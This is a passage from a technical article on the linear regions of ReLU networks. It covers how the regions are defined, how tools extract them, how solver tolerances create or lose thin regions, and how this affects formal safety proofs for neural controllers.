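| off, on, off | on, on, off | x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 0 |
| on, on, off | on, on, off | x > 0, y > x | −x |
| on, on, off | off, on, off | x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | −y |
| on, off, off | off, off, off | x > 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| on, off, on | off, off, on | x > 0, y < 0 | −y |
| off, off, on | off, off, on | x ≤ 0, y < 0 | −y |
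| off, off, off | off, off, off | x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 0 |

Two of the seven regions are rays along the x-axis. The number of regions depends on the definition:

| Definition | What counts as one region | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, but only if it has volume | 5 |
| Convex region | One polyhedron in the smallest face-to-face division on which the function is affine | 4 |
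| Open connected region | A largest open connected set on which the function is affine | 3 |
| Closed connected region | A largest closed connected set with volume on which the function is affine | 3 |
| Affine region | All the inputs that share one affine formula, connected or not | 3 |

The three regions with volume and output −y form a single wedge. Its angle is 225 degrees, so it isn't convex. The convex definition therefore requires cutting it in two, and the cut can go in infinitely many places.

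Closed connected regions can have odd shapes. The one with output 0 consists of the upper-left quadrant and the positive x-axis, because the output is also 0 along that ray. Closed regions can also join at a single point. The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−y) − ReLU(x − y) is zero on the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, which touch only at the origin, so they form one closed connected region but two open ones.

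Confusing the definitions has led to errors. Stargalla and colleagues found that Wang's algorithm, which merges touching regions with the same formula, does not produce the intended closed connected regions. It can count open connected regions instead if it merges only regions that share a face of dimension n − 1. Huchette and colleagues define regions by activation pattern but later ignore those without volume, so they effectively use the second definition. Two correct extraction tools can therefore report different numbers of regions for the same network, so a mismatch is not by itself evidence of a numerical error.

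### Continuous outputs

Vincent and Schwager make every inequality non-strict because a neuron whose pre-activation is zero at some input outputs zero there whether it counts as on or off. Relabelling such neurons therefore doesn't change the network's output at that input, which is also why a tool can discard lower-dimensional regions.

Every input in a lower-dimensional region lies on the boundary of at least one region with volume. The network has finitely many regions, and finitely many lower-dimensional ones cannot fill any ball around the input, however small, so some region with volume comes arbitrarily close to it. Because the output is continuous, that region's affine map gives the correct value at the input. In the example above, the output on the ray x > 0, y = 0 is 0, and the formula −y from the regions on either side also gives 0.

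Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, build their partition from the regions with volume and their boundaries. The boundaries are essential because a tool that stored ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) as "x for x > 0" and "−x for x < 0" would have no formula for x = 0.

The argument applies to the network's values but not to its slopes. Let h(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x everywhere. At x = 0 both neurons are off, so the folded weights for that activation pattern are zero and the pattern's formula is the constant 0. This formula gives the correct value at x = 0, but its slope is 0 instead of −1.

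This question matters for barrier certificates, which are functions used to prove that a system stays safe. The set where a barrier certificate h is at least zero must contain every starting state and no unsafe state, and no trajectory may leave it. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that the last condition can be checked using only regions with volume. For each such region that the boundary h = 0 crosses or shares a face with, the region's formula for h must not decrease in the system's direction of motion at any point in the region where h = 0. The theorem assumes that the set is the closure of its interior and that its boundary is exactly where h = 0.

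With h(x) = −x, the set is x ≤ 0. A system that moves to the right leaves this set at x = 0, and the formula −x correctly shows h decreasing there. The both-off pattern gives a constant formula, which shows no decrease, so a verifier that used it would accept an unsafe system. The verifier has to discard the lower-dimensional region in this case.

Leaving out the lower-dimensional pieces also saves work. An earlier method had to check every intersection of the regions that meet at the boundary, and m regions with a common point have 2^m − 1 such combinations. Ren and colleagues verified or refuted all 24 certificates in their experiments, whereas the earlier method verified only five, all for a system with two state variables.

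### Discrete actions and tie-breaking

An argmax controller picks the action with the highest score. The scores are continuous functions of the input, but the chosen action is not. If action 1 scores 0 and action 2 scores x, the controller picks action 1 for x < 0 and action 2 for x > 0. At x = 0 the scores agree, as the continuity argument guarantees, but two closed polyhedra that meet there assign different actions to the same input, so the controller needs a tie-breaking rule.

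Chang and colleagues assume that the network and the decision tree use the same deterministic rule, and their example picks the action with the lowest index. They build the tree from the root, and keep track of the domain of each node, which is the set of inputs that reach it. Three rules determine what happens at a node:

1. If a hidden neuron is on at some inputs in the domain and off at others, split on the first such neuron. Inputs where its pre-activation is at most zero go left, and those where it is positive go right.
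2. If no hidden neuron splits the domain but two actions can each have the highest score somewhere in it, split on the difference between their scores.
3. Otherwise, make a leaf and store the one action that wins throughout the domain.

Linear programs decide whether the sets in these rules are empty.

Their equivalence theorem states that the tree and the network choose the same action at every real-valued input. At a leaf, every hidden neuron is either on throughout the domain or off throughout it, so by induction over the layers, the folded scores equal the network's. The tree and the network also break ties by the same rule, so they choose the same action.

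The last step works only if the splits in rule 2 assign ties to the correct side. The paper's example has inputs x₀ and x₁, one hidden neuron that computes ReLU(x₁), and three actions with scores 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x₁). Action 1 scores highest below x₁ = 0.001, and action 3 scores highest above it. They tie on the line x₁ = 0.001, where the lowest-index rule picks action 1.

The printed split formula subtracts score 3 from score 1 and sends an input left if the result is zero or negative. Tied inputs therefore go left, along with inputs where action 3 wins. If the left leaf stores action 3, the tree disagrees with the network along the whole line of ties. Taken literally, however, rule 2 never makes this leaf, because both actions still reach the highest score somewhere in the left child's domain. The algorithm would repeat the same split forever.

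This looks like a sign error, because the paper's description of rule 2 puts the first action on the left. Subtracting score 1 from score 3 sends ties left, to action 1, as intended. The check for further splits must also apply the tie-breaking rule, so that action 3 no longer counts as a possible winner on the line.

A verifier's encoding of the controller can cause a similar problem. Suppose it requires "action 3, or x₁ < 0.001" and also "action 1, or x₁ > 0.001". At x₁ = 0.001 no action satisfies both conditions, so the verifier treats the state as impossible and ignores everything that could follow from it. With ≤ and ≥ instead, both actions are allowed there and the verifier checks both, which may cause a false alarm but cannot hide a danger.

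### What the tree experiments measured

Chang and colleagues trained controllers for 10 million steps on MountainCar and CartPole and converted each one into a tree in under a minute. They measured the size of the trees and the time taken to build, run and verify them, but did not test whether the tree and the network agree at ties.

The MountainCar experiment tested whether the car reaches the top of the hill within T steps from any starting position between −0.11 and −0.1, with a velocity of exactly zero. The first encoding put all T steps in one formula, which needs T copies of the controller. Verification took more than 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps for a network with a single hidden neuron, and beyond 64 steps for its three-leaf tree. On CartPole, neither version finished within that time for more than 10 steps.

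They then computed the reachable states one or two steps at a time and enclosed each set of states in a rectangle. This let them handle 200 steps of MountainCar and 25 of CartPole, and their headline speed-ups come from this method. The rectangles include states that the system cannot reach, so the method can fail to verify a safe controller. The tree's advantage grew with the number of network layers, although deeper networks also produced trees that were slower to run.

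A wrong action on a single line would hardly affect these speed-ups, but it could affect the proof's validity, because one different action changes the states that follow.

### Ties with volume

A tie can also cover a large part of the input space. If the bias of score 1 in the example were 0 instead of 0.001, all three scores would be 0 wherever x₁ ≤ 0, which is half of the plane. Quantisation could cause this, since a fixed-point format with steps of 1/256 rounds 0.001 to 0.

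In MountainCar, x₁ is the car's velocity, and the three actions are, in order, push left, do nothing, and push right. When the car is moving left, a program that picks the lowest index pushes it left, which helps it build up a swing. A program that picks the highest index pushes it right and brakes it, even though both programs have the same weights and compute the same scores.

More generally, such a tie occurs wherever the whole last hidden layer is off and two outputs share the highest bias. This also complicates Rule 2, because the difference between the tied scores is zero throughout the domain, so splitting on it sends every input left and doesn't divide the domain. The algorithm stops only if its test for possible winners includes the tie-breaking rule.

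Rounding can also determine the action on a whole region. Suppose that the second hidden layer has two neurons with biases 0.1 and 0.2, that score 1 is the sum of their outputs, and that score 2 is the constant 0.3. Wherever the first layer is entirely off, score 1 is 0.1 + 0.2. The difference between the two scores is then the constant t = 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 from the three-line example, so the number format decides which action wins:

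| Arithmetic | Higher score | Action with the lowest-index rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal | tie | 1 |
| Stored binary32 values, added exactly | score 2, by 2^−27 | 2 |
| Computed in binary32 | tie | 1 |
| Stored binary64 values, added exactly | score 1, by 2^−55 | 1 |
| Computed in binary64 | score 1, by 2^−54 | 1 |

For the binary32 network, an exact extraction tool assigns action 2 to the entire region, which is correct for the real-number network, but the program takes action 1 there. Checking both actions would still be sound, but on a region this large it may well make the proof fail. It is better to change one of the biases before deployment so that one action wins by a clear margin.

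### Testing for volume with a linear program

A linear program cannot contain strict inequalities. For example, there is no largest x with x < 1, because any candidate can be moved closer to 1. Solvers therefore work with closed sets, on which a bounded linear expression attains its maximum. Ren and colleagues say they could not turn the earlier condition for barrier certificates directly into optimisation problems because it includes strict inequalities.

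Replacing > with ≥ can make an impossible pattern look possible. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are never both on, but x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0 have the solution x = 0.

The standard solution is to add a variable t that measures how much room the inequalities leave. If the region's inequalities are aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, the linear program is:

maximise t subject to aᵢ·x + t ≤ bᵢ for every i, and t ≤ 1.

The limit t ≤ 1 keeps t finite when the region is unbounded. The region has volume exactly when the maximum value of t is positive. If it is positive, the solution satisfies every inequality strictly, so a small ball around it fits inside the region. Conversely, if the region has volume, a point in its interior satisfies every inequality strictly, and t can take a positive value there, namely the smallest gap between the two sides of an inequality (or 1, if that is smaller).

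A variation adds t only to the strict inequalities, which come from the on neurons. A positive maximum then means that the pattern occurs, whether or not its region has volume. Together the two tests distinguish all the cases for the pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x):

| Pattern | Maximum with t in the strict inequalities | Maximum with t in all inequalities | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, off | 1 | 1 | has volume |
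| off, on | 1 | 1 | has volume |
| off, off | 1 | 0 | a single point |
| on, on | 0 | 0 | empty |

Both tests must leave out inequalities whose coefficients are all zero. In each region of the seven-region example, at least one second-layer neuron has a pre-activation that is zero throughout, which gives the inequality 0 ≤ 0. Adding t turns this into t ≤ 0, so the volume test would reject all five regions that have volume. A tool should check these constant inequalities separately, because they hold either throughout the region or nowhere and don't affect its shape.

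To find the exact dimension of a polyhedron, Ren and colleagues minimise and maximise the left-hand side of each inequality. If the two results are equal, the inequality always holds with equality. The dimension is n minus the number of linearly independent equalities.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that, for a network with rational weights, the dimension of any pattern's region can be found in time polynomial in the size of the network's description. The folded weights can have many more digits than the original weights, but the number of digits grows only polynomially, and linear programs with rational coefficients are solvable in polynomial time. Counting the regions is much harder. Even with one hidden layer, it is #P-hard under all six definitions, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. So there is no known fast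 way to check a tool's total independently.

With an ordinary solver, a maximum close to zero may be due to the feasibility tolerance, so the volume test is then inconclusive.

### When a tool can discard regions without volume

For a continuous output, a tool can discard lower-dimensional regions if it keeps the boundaries of the others, but it must discard them before intersecting the regions with a set of starting states. In the MountainCar experiment, the starting states form a line segment because the velocity is exactly zero. Every region's intersection with this segment has zero area, so a tool that tested for volume after intersecting would discard everything and find no unsafe trajectories.

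The same experiment shows why ignoring boundaries is risky, even though a random state has zero probability of lying on one. Controlled systems often start at rest, and in the worked example the hidden neuron switches at exactly x₁ = 0.

For a controller with discrete actions, it is still safe to discard the lower-dimensional regions of the hidden neurons, because the remaining regions give the correct scores everywhere. However, the tool must keep every set of inputs on which an action can win or tie, even if the set has no volume. Suppose that the actions "wait", "left" and "right" have scores 0, x and −x. Either "left" or "right" wins at every x except 0, where all three tie and the lowest-index rule picks "wait". If waiting leaves the system where it is, a system that starts at 0 stays there. A tool that kept only the sets with volume would drop "wait" altogether, and a verifier could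 then wrongly prove that the system always moves away from 0.

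## How do linear-program tolerances create, lose or merge regions?

In exact arithmetic, a linear program can determine whether a region exists and whether it has volume. An ordinary solver works in binary64 and accepts points that slightly violate the constraints, so it cannot distinguish a very thin region from an empty one. A tool that relies on the solver's result may therefore store regions that do not exist, and safeguards against this may discard real ones.

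Take the network

f(x) = 10⁸·(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 10⁻⁸)).

Its output is 0 up to x = 0, climbs to 1 at x = 10⁻⁸, and stays there.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Region | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < x ≤ 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸x |
| on | on | x > 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| off | on | empty | 1 − 10⁸x |

The second region is a sliver: it has volume, but it is thinner than the tolerance of most solvers.

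### Three questions for the solver

Extraction tools ask a solver three kinds of question:

- Is this side of a split empty? The solver looks for any point that satisfies all the inequalities.
- Is this inequality redundant? The solver drops it and checks whether its left-hand side can then exceed its right-hand side.
- Does this region have volume? The solver maximises r subject to aᵢ·x + ‖aᵢ‖r ≤ bᵢ for every i, where ‖aᵢ‖ is the length of the coefficient vector. The maximum is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside, known as the inscribed radius.

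By default, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX allow constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶, and the open-source solvers HiGHS and GLPK allow up to 10⁻⁷. Gurobi and CPLEX users can tighten this tolerance to 10⁻⁹ but no further. Vincent and Schwager use GLPK, while Gaines and Bi use Gurobi.

With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the solver reports all four patterns of f as nonempty. The off–on pattern requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻⁸, which no x satisfies, but the solver would accept any x from −9.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ because each violates the conditions by at most 10⁻⁶. Over that interval the pattern's formula, 1 − 10⁸x, falls from 100 to −99, although f always stays between 0 and 1. A verifier could therefore report an unsafe output that the network never produces.

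The volume test does no better at this tolerance. The sliver's inscribed radius is 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the same program gives −5 × 10⁻⁹ for the empty pattern. The solver can't reliably distinguish these two values because it allows errors a hundred times larger.

If every coefficient vector has length 1 and the solver violates no constraint by more than its tolerance τ, a computed radius r guarantees a true radius of at least r − τ. So a computed radius above τ proves that the region has volume, and a smaller one is inconclusive. Most tools discard any region whose computed radius is at most a threshold ε, which can lose real regions. The feasibility tolerance by itself mainly creates regions, because it only enlarges the set of acceptable points.

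### What a tolerance means in each row

A solver accepts points that violate a constraint a·x ≤ b by up to its tolerance, which corresponds to a distance in input space of the tolerance divided by ‖a‖. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the row 10⁻⁴x ≤ 0 allows x up to 0.01, while the row 10⁴x ≤ 0 allows x only up to 10⁻¹⁰. Folding produces rows with very different norms because each layer multiplies the coefficients by another set of weights. Solvers also rescale rows internally, so a point that meets the tolerance in the rescaled problem may violate the original constraints by more than the tolerance.

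Scaling alone can determine whether a tool finds the sliver in f. The function can also be written as ReLU(10⁸x) − ReLU(10⁸x − 1), which gives the sliver the rows 10⁸x ≥ 0 and 10⁸x ≤ 1. A solver easily finds the sliver in this form, because the midpoint satisfies both rows with 0.5 to spare. Dividing each row by 10⁸ gives x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 10⁻⁸, and the sliver is again narrower than the tolerance.

Scaling rows to length 1 is still useful because the tolerance then means the same distance for every row. But dividing by a length close to zero can turn rounding error into a boundary. Suppose a neuron's folded weights should cancel exactly, giving the row 0·x ≤ 0, but rounding leaves 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷x ≤ 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Scaling turns this into x ≤ 1, and the tool cannot tell from the scaled row that the boundary is false. A tool could treat very short rows as zero, but it might then drop a real boundary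 of a neuron with tiny weights. That boundary can still matter, because a later layer may multiply the neuron's output by a large number.

Vincent and Schwager make an exception only for coefficients that are exactly zero. If a neuron's pre-activation is ā·x − b̄ and ā = 0, their definition keeps the row as 0·x ≤ b̄. This is correct for an off neuron. For a neuron that is on throughout the region, b̄ is negative, so the row is false and the whole region appears empty. The right-hand side should be −b̄, the same sign change their formula applies to every other on neuron. This looks like a slip in the printed formula, but a program that followed it literally would fail often, because neurons with a constant positive pre-activation are common in deep networks.

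### Reachable Polyhedral Marching

RPM explores the regions outwards from a starting point, crossing from one to the next through their facets, the flat sides of dimension n − 1.

1. Evaluate the network at the starting point to get an activation pattern.
2. Fold the weights to get one inequality per hidden neuron, and scale each one to length 1.
3. Remove numerical duplicates.
4. Remove the other redundant inequalities. Those that remain are the region's facets.
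5. For each facet, work out the activation pattern on its other side.
6. Add each new pattern to a queue, take the next one from it, and repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

The starting point must lie inside a region and not on a boundary. This rules out the origin, an obvious choice for a controller, whenever a first-layer neuron has zero bias.

Step 3 matters because duplicate rows can make the redundancy test give wrong results. If a program tested each row against the complete list, it would drop both copies of a duplicated row, since each implies the other, and the facet would be lost. RPM deletes rows one at a time, so one of two exact copies survives. When copies differ in their last digits, solver errors can make both look necessary, and Vincent and Schwager call it critical to remove such copies first. Removing them requires a separate tolerance for deciding when two rows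 are equal, which the paper does not specify.

Redundancy tests take up much of the work. A network with 300 hidden neurons and 40,000 regions can need up to 12 million tests. Vincent and Schwager first compute a box around each region and remove inequalities that hold throughout the box, which eliminates as many as 90% of the redundant ones. That still leaves over a million linear programs, so an error rate of one in a million would probably still damage the partition.

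Gaines and Bi relax the tested inequality by raising its right-hand side by 1, so the linear program always has a finite maximum. This relaxation does not help with the sliver in f. In the left region, x ≤ 0 is a facet because removing it raises the maximum of x from 0 to 10⁻⁸, and that increase stays below the tolerance however large the relaxation is.

When a redundancy test in RPM wrongly removes a facet, the search often still finds the region behind it, because that region usually has other facets through which the search can enter. In one dimension, or between long parallel boundaries, the search may have no other route to the region and so miss it.

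### Which neurons to flip

Step 5 relies on a theorem about two regions that share a facet on the hyperplane a·x = b, with a·x ≤ b in the old region. The theorem compares each neuron's scaled row in the old region with the row for a·x ≤ b.

- If the row is neither equal to the shared row nor zero, the neuron's activation stays the same.
- If it is equal or zero, then in the new region the row must be either zero or the negative of the shared row, and the program sets the activation to make this true.

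The proof uses continuity. In the first case, the neuron's pre-activation is nonzero in the interior of the facet, so it keeps its sign just beyond the facet. In the second case, the pre-activation is zero all over the facet, so the new region's formula for it must also be zero there. The facet has enough independent points that the new row must be a multiple of the shared one. The multiple cannot be +1, because the new region would then satisfy both a·x ≤ b and a·x ≥ b, so it would have no volume.

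The zero rows are needed because a neuron whose row is zero in one region can turn on across a facet. For example, the neuron with pre-activation ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 1) has a zero row for −1 < x < 0, but it has a nonzero row and is on for x > 0. If the row is also zero in the new region, both "on" and "off" satisfy the theorem. The program should then choose "off", as the definition of the pattern does, because otherwise it may store the same region twice.

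The first version of RPM, which Vincent and Schwager presented at a robotics conference, used a simpler rule. It also recomputed the affected rows, but it switched a neuron off if its new row was zero and flipped it otherwise. This rule fails for a second-layer neuron with pre-activation ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The neuron is on for both x < 0 and x > 0, and its row matches the facet. The rule flips it to off, so the search replaces the whole right-hand side with a region containing only the point x = 0. The later theorem correctly sets the neuron to on.

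Even the later theorem assumes that real numbers are compared exactly, but a program compares rounded ones. The neurons x + 3y and 3x + 9y switch on the same line, but after scaling their rows may differ in the last digit. If they do, a search using a strict comparison flips only one of the neurons and produces an empty pattern. A loose comparison avoids this but also merges the two boundaries of f. The search then flips both of f's neurons together and goes straight from x ≤ 0 to the region with output 1. If the tool keeps the first of the two rows it treats as duplicates, it stores that region as x ≥ 0, and the extracted map jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin.

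### Hyperlyve's facet search

Hyperlyve, the tool that Yarbrough and colleagues built to verify Lyapunov functions, also crosses facets, but it works through the network layer by layer. Within each region of one layer, called the parent, it searches for the regions that the next layer creates:

1. Find one region inside the parent as a seed.
2. Take a facet that is not part of the parent's boundary, and flip every neuron whose hyperplane coincides with it.
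3. Skip the new pattern if the search has already visited it. Otherwise mark it as visited.
4. Compute the inscribed radius r of the new region, and discard the region if r ≤ ε.
5. Otherwise, use the program Qhull to find its facets and corners, and continue the search from there.

All neurons in step 2 belong to one layer, so each has a fixed hyperplane inside the parent. The parents are independent of each other, so different processor cores can search them at the same time.

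The printed algorithm builds the new region from only the old region's facets. This would omit any hyperplane that bounds the new region but not the old one, so the implementation presumably uses all the inequalities of the parent and the current layer.

Step 4 is useful because Qhull requires a point strictly inside the region and divides each row by the distance from that point to the corresponding hyperplane. For the sliver in f, this distance is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the division multiplies the coefficients by at least 200 million. Some positive threshold is hard to avoid in floating-point arithmetic, but the paper gives no value for ε.

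Yarbrough and colleagues claim that Hyperlyve is sound and complete, meaning that it accepts a Lyapunov function exactly when the function is valid. Their proof depends on a lemma that the search returns every region. They argue that no region can be isolated from all the others, and that the search finds any region bordering a known one by flipping the shared facet. They do not account for step 4 in this argument, so the lemma holds for ε = 0 with exact arithmetic, but a program with a positive ε can reach a region and then discard it.

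The search can also lose regions that it can reach only through the discarded one. For example, if a parent covers −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and two neurons of the next layer switch at x = 0 and x = 10⁻⁸, a search that starts on the left flips the first neuron, finds the sliver between them, and discards it. The search can't reach the right-hand side without crossing the sliver, so the tool misses half of the parent. Hyperlyve starts its search of the first layer from many sampled points, which would normally include some on each side, but its algorithm uses a single seed in each parent of the deeper layers. Keeping the sliver as undecided and continuing the search from it would be safer.

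A missed region can also invalidate a stability proof. Suppose an oscillator's state circles the origin at a constant distance, so it never settles. The plane is divided into eight sectors of almost 45 degrees and a ninth that is extremely thin. A candidate Lyapunov function V is linear on each sector, zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. Along the unit circle, in the direction of rotation, V halves across each wide sector and returns to its starting value across the thin one. Because 1/2 is less than the cosine of 45 degrees, V decreases along the motion throughout every wide sector. A verifier that discarded only the thin sector would therefore declare the oscillator asymptotically stable.

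A ReLU network can represent this V for a sector of any width, so no positive ε is small enough to exclude the problem. Such a function needs a very large slope, and training is unlikely to produce one by accident. But Hyperlyve retrains V until the verifier finds no more counterexamples, so training could in principle produce a V whose remaining violations the verifier misses.

The paper states a second exclusion, in which the tool does not check the decrease condition where every coordinate is smaller than 10⁻⁶ in absolute value. V cannot decrease at the equilibrium itself, and rounding prevents the tool from excluding only that point. The three tools it is compared with exclude regions with radii of about 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 0.1.

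### How fast the searches are

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with RPM and with Relucent, the tool of Gaines and Bi, on a 64-core processor. These are the times in seconds for the networks on which none of the tools returned an error:

| Network | Inputs | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 280,217 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 77.6 |
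| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 6,370,164 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 940.2 |

The paper's headline speedup of "over 150×" is for Hyperlyve over Relucent on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance network for drones. Hyperlyve is about 44 times faster than RPM on the same network, though RPM is faster on the two smallest networks. The speedup on large networks is impressive and makes some previously impractical extractions practical. But the table gives only one region count per network, so it does not show whether the tools found the same regions.

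### Five ways to get the partition wrong

| Error | Usual cause | Example | Effect on a safety proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom region | The solver accepts an empty pattern | Outputs from −99 to 100 near x = 0 | False alarm |
| Lost sliver | The inscribed radius is at most ε | No output strictly between 0 and 1 | Can hide a danger |
| Merged hyperplanes | The duplicate test is too loose | A jump from 0 to 1 at x = 0 | Can hide a danger |
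| Wrong flip | The row comparison or the flipping rule fails | An empty pattern replaces the right-hand side | Can hide everything beyond the facet |
| Pruned branch | An early layer's region looks empty | The tool never tries the later layers inside it | Can hide a danger |

A phantom region is the least harmful of these errors if the verifier checks every stored region, because it only adds cases to check. It becomes harmful when a program uses the list of regions to compute outputs and takes the first region that appears to contain the input.

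The other errors can produce false proofs. Suppose f sets the position of a valve, and positions between 0.4 and 0.6 are unsafe. Without the sliver, the extracted map outputs only 0 and 1, so a verifier would prove the controller safe even though the network outputs 0.5 at x = 5 × 10⁻⁹.

Layer-by-layer methods can prune branches. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer-by-layer method that keeps a witness for each region, a point known to lie inside it. When the algorithm adds a neuron, the witness shows that one side of the neuron's hyperplane is nonempty. The algorithm then solves a linear program to find a witness on the other side, and if it finds none, it never considers that side again.

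Suppose the second layer has nine neurons with pre-activations f(x) − 0.1, f(x) − 0.2, …, f(x) − 0.9. All nine switch inside the sliver and divide it into ten regions, so one wrong LP result in the first layer removes all ten. No regions outside the sliver are lost, because later layers only subdivide the sliver. In a facet search, one wrong result can also remove regions outside it.

The witness must also lie strictly inside its region. A linear-program solver often returns a corner, which can lie exactly on the next neuron's hyperplane. Drammis and colleagues' rule then assigns the corner to the negative side even if the rest of the region is on the positive side, which creates a phantom region. Maximising the slack, as in the exact volume test, avoids this.

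### A sliver with 840 million inputs

A sliver can contain many floating-point numbers even though it occupies almost no space. The sliver in f covers one part in 200 million of the interval from −1 to 1, but it contains 841,731,191 binary32 numbers. That is 79% of all those between 0 and 1, because floating-point numbers are closer together near zero. An interval of the same width just above 1 contains none, since the numbers there are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart.

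A system can also visit a region often even when the region's volume is small. For example, a state that starts at 1 and halves at every step enters the sliver at step 27, and in binary32 it stays there until it rounds to zero at step 150. Stable systems approach their equilibrium, so a sliver beside the equilibrium may contain most of a trajectory.

Tiny polyhedra also occur in real controllers. Vincent and Schwager computed the states from which their taxiing aircraft settles at one of two equilibria. They found 13,805 polyhedra, some of which were too small to plot except as dots.

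A small inscribed radius limits how far any point in a region can be from a neighbouring region. Every point of a convex region with inscribed radius r lies within r of its boundary, because otherwise a larger ball would fit around that point. Suppose a region is missing from the list, but the list contains the region across the facet nearest to some point in it. The neighbouring region's formula gives the correct output at the closest point on that facet, and the output at the original point differs from this value by at most L·r, where L is the steepest slope of the network. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives an upper bound on L.

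For a network with L = 10, discarding an isolated region of radius 10⁻⁶ misses an output change of at most 10⁻⁵. In f, L is 10⁸ and r is 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the bound is 0.5, and the output in the middle of the sliver differs by 0.5 from the output on both sides. A tool can therefore discard thin regions soundly if it adds L·ε to the error bound of a continuous output. It must treat adjacent discarded slivers as one thicker gap and still search beyond them.

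### What the usual checks miss

The simplest check is to compare the network's output with the extracted map's on random inputs. This finds large missing regions quickly, but a 95% chance of hitting the sliver in f would require about 600 million uniform samples from −1 to 1. Drawing uniformly from the binary32 numbers in the same interval works far better here, because about 40% of them lie in the sliver. This method is weak when a thin region far from zero contains few representable inputs. Some disagreements will also come from the network's own rounding. At x = 1, for example, 1 − 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1 in binary32, so the program outputs 0 instead of 1.

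Another check adds up the volumes of the regions and compares the total with the volume of the input domain. It would expose a facet search that had missed half of a parent. In binary64 it could even detect that the sliver in f is missing, because the lengths would add up to 2 − 10⁻⁸ instead of 2. But if the tool has merged the two hyperplanes, the stored regions cover the interval and the total is correct. A gap can also cancel an overlap elsewhere. With many inputs, exact volumes take a very long time to compute, and the error of an estimate would hide any sliver.

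For a network with one hidden layer in general position, the number of regions is known, which provides another check. The counts of Gaines and Bi fall slightly short of it. Deeper networks have no such formula, but Gaines and Bi prove that in a network without degeneracies, every region has at least as many facets as the number of inputs or the width of the first layer, whichever is smaller. A computed region with fewer has lost a facet, but this check would miss most lost facets because the region would usually still have enough.

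Matching facets is more informative, because every facet inside the domain should also belong to a region on its other side. An unmatched facet means that a region was lost or the search stopped too early. But the comparison needs a tolerance. If that tolerance exceeds 10⁻⁸, the facets at x = 0 and x = 10⁻⁸ match each other, and the check misses the loss of the region between them.

The check becomes much stronger if the tool also compares the two formulas on each shared facet, where they must agree because a ReLU network is continuous. For f, one formula gives 0 and the other gives 1, which reveals the missing sliver. The check would still miss a sliver across which the output barely changes, but losing one usually matters little.

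The exception is a spike. The network

g(x) = 10⁸·(ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 10⁻⁸) + ReLU(x − 2 × 10⁻⁸))

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within an interval of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If a tool merges the three hyperplanes, the formula is 0 on both sides. The volumes add up, the facets match, the formulas agree, and uniform sampling will almost certainly miss the spike. The slope bound still gives a warning: the gap has radius 10⁻⁸ and the slope is 10⁸, which allows an error of 1, exactly the height of the spike.

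## How far does the running network depart from the one that was extracted?

Even an extraction tool that lost no regions and rounded no coefficients would leave the execution error, which is the difference between the outputs of the real-number network and the running network. A sound conversion needs a proven bound on this error for every input the program can receive.

### The error of one neuron

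A neuron with n inputs computes s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The program rounds after each multiplication and addition, and each rounding multiplies the exact result by a factor 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. If the program adds the products from left to right and then adds the bias, the first product goes through one multiplication and n additions, so it is multiplied by n + 1 such factors. No later term has more.

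A product of k factors of this kind differs from 1 by at most γₖ = (1 + u)ᵏ − 1, which is close to ku when ku is small. If ŝ is the computed value, adding up the errors of all the terms gives

|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ₊₁(|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ| + |b|).

The bound holds for every order of addition because no term can go through more than n additions. It also covers fused multiply-adds, because they only leave out roundings.

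The right-hand side depends on the sizes of the terms, not the size of their sum. When large terms nearly cancel, the error can exceed the sum, and the neuron may then be on when it should be off.

For the three-interval network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the error bound is tight at some inputs and loose at others. The second neuron performs a single subtraction, with an error of at most u|x − 1|. At x = 16,777,218, the binary32 program outputs 2 instead of 1, so the actual error is 1, and the bound is also about 1. At x = 1,000, the bound is 6 × 10⁻⁵, but the program makes no error because 999 needs no rounding.

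The formula assumes that no value overflows. Products too close to zero for binary32's normal range each add a further error of at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Some software replaces these results with zero, which raises the limit on the error to 2⁻¹²⁶ per operation. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in binary32 and binary64 and offers no supported way to turn it off. Errors this small rarely matter for a continuous output.

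### From one layer to the next

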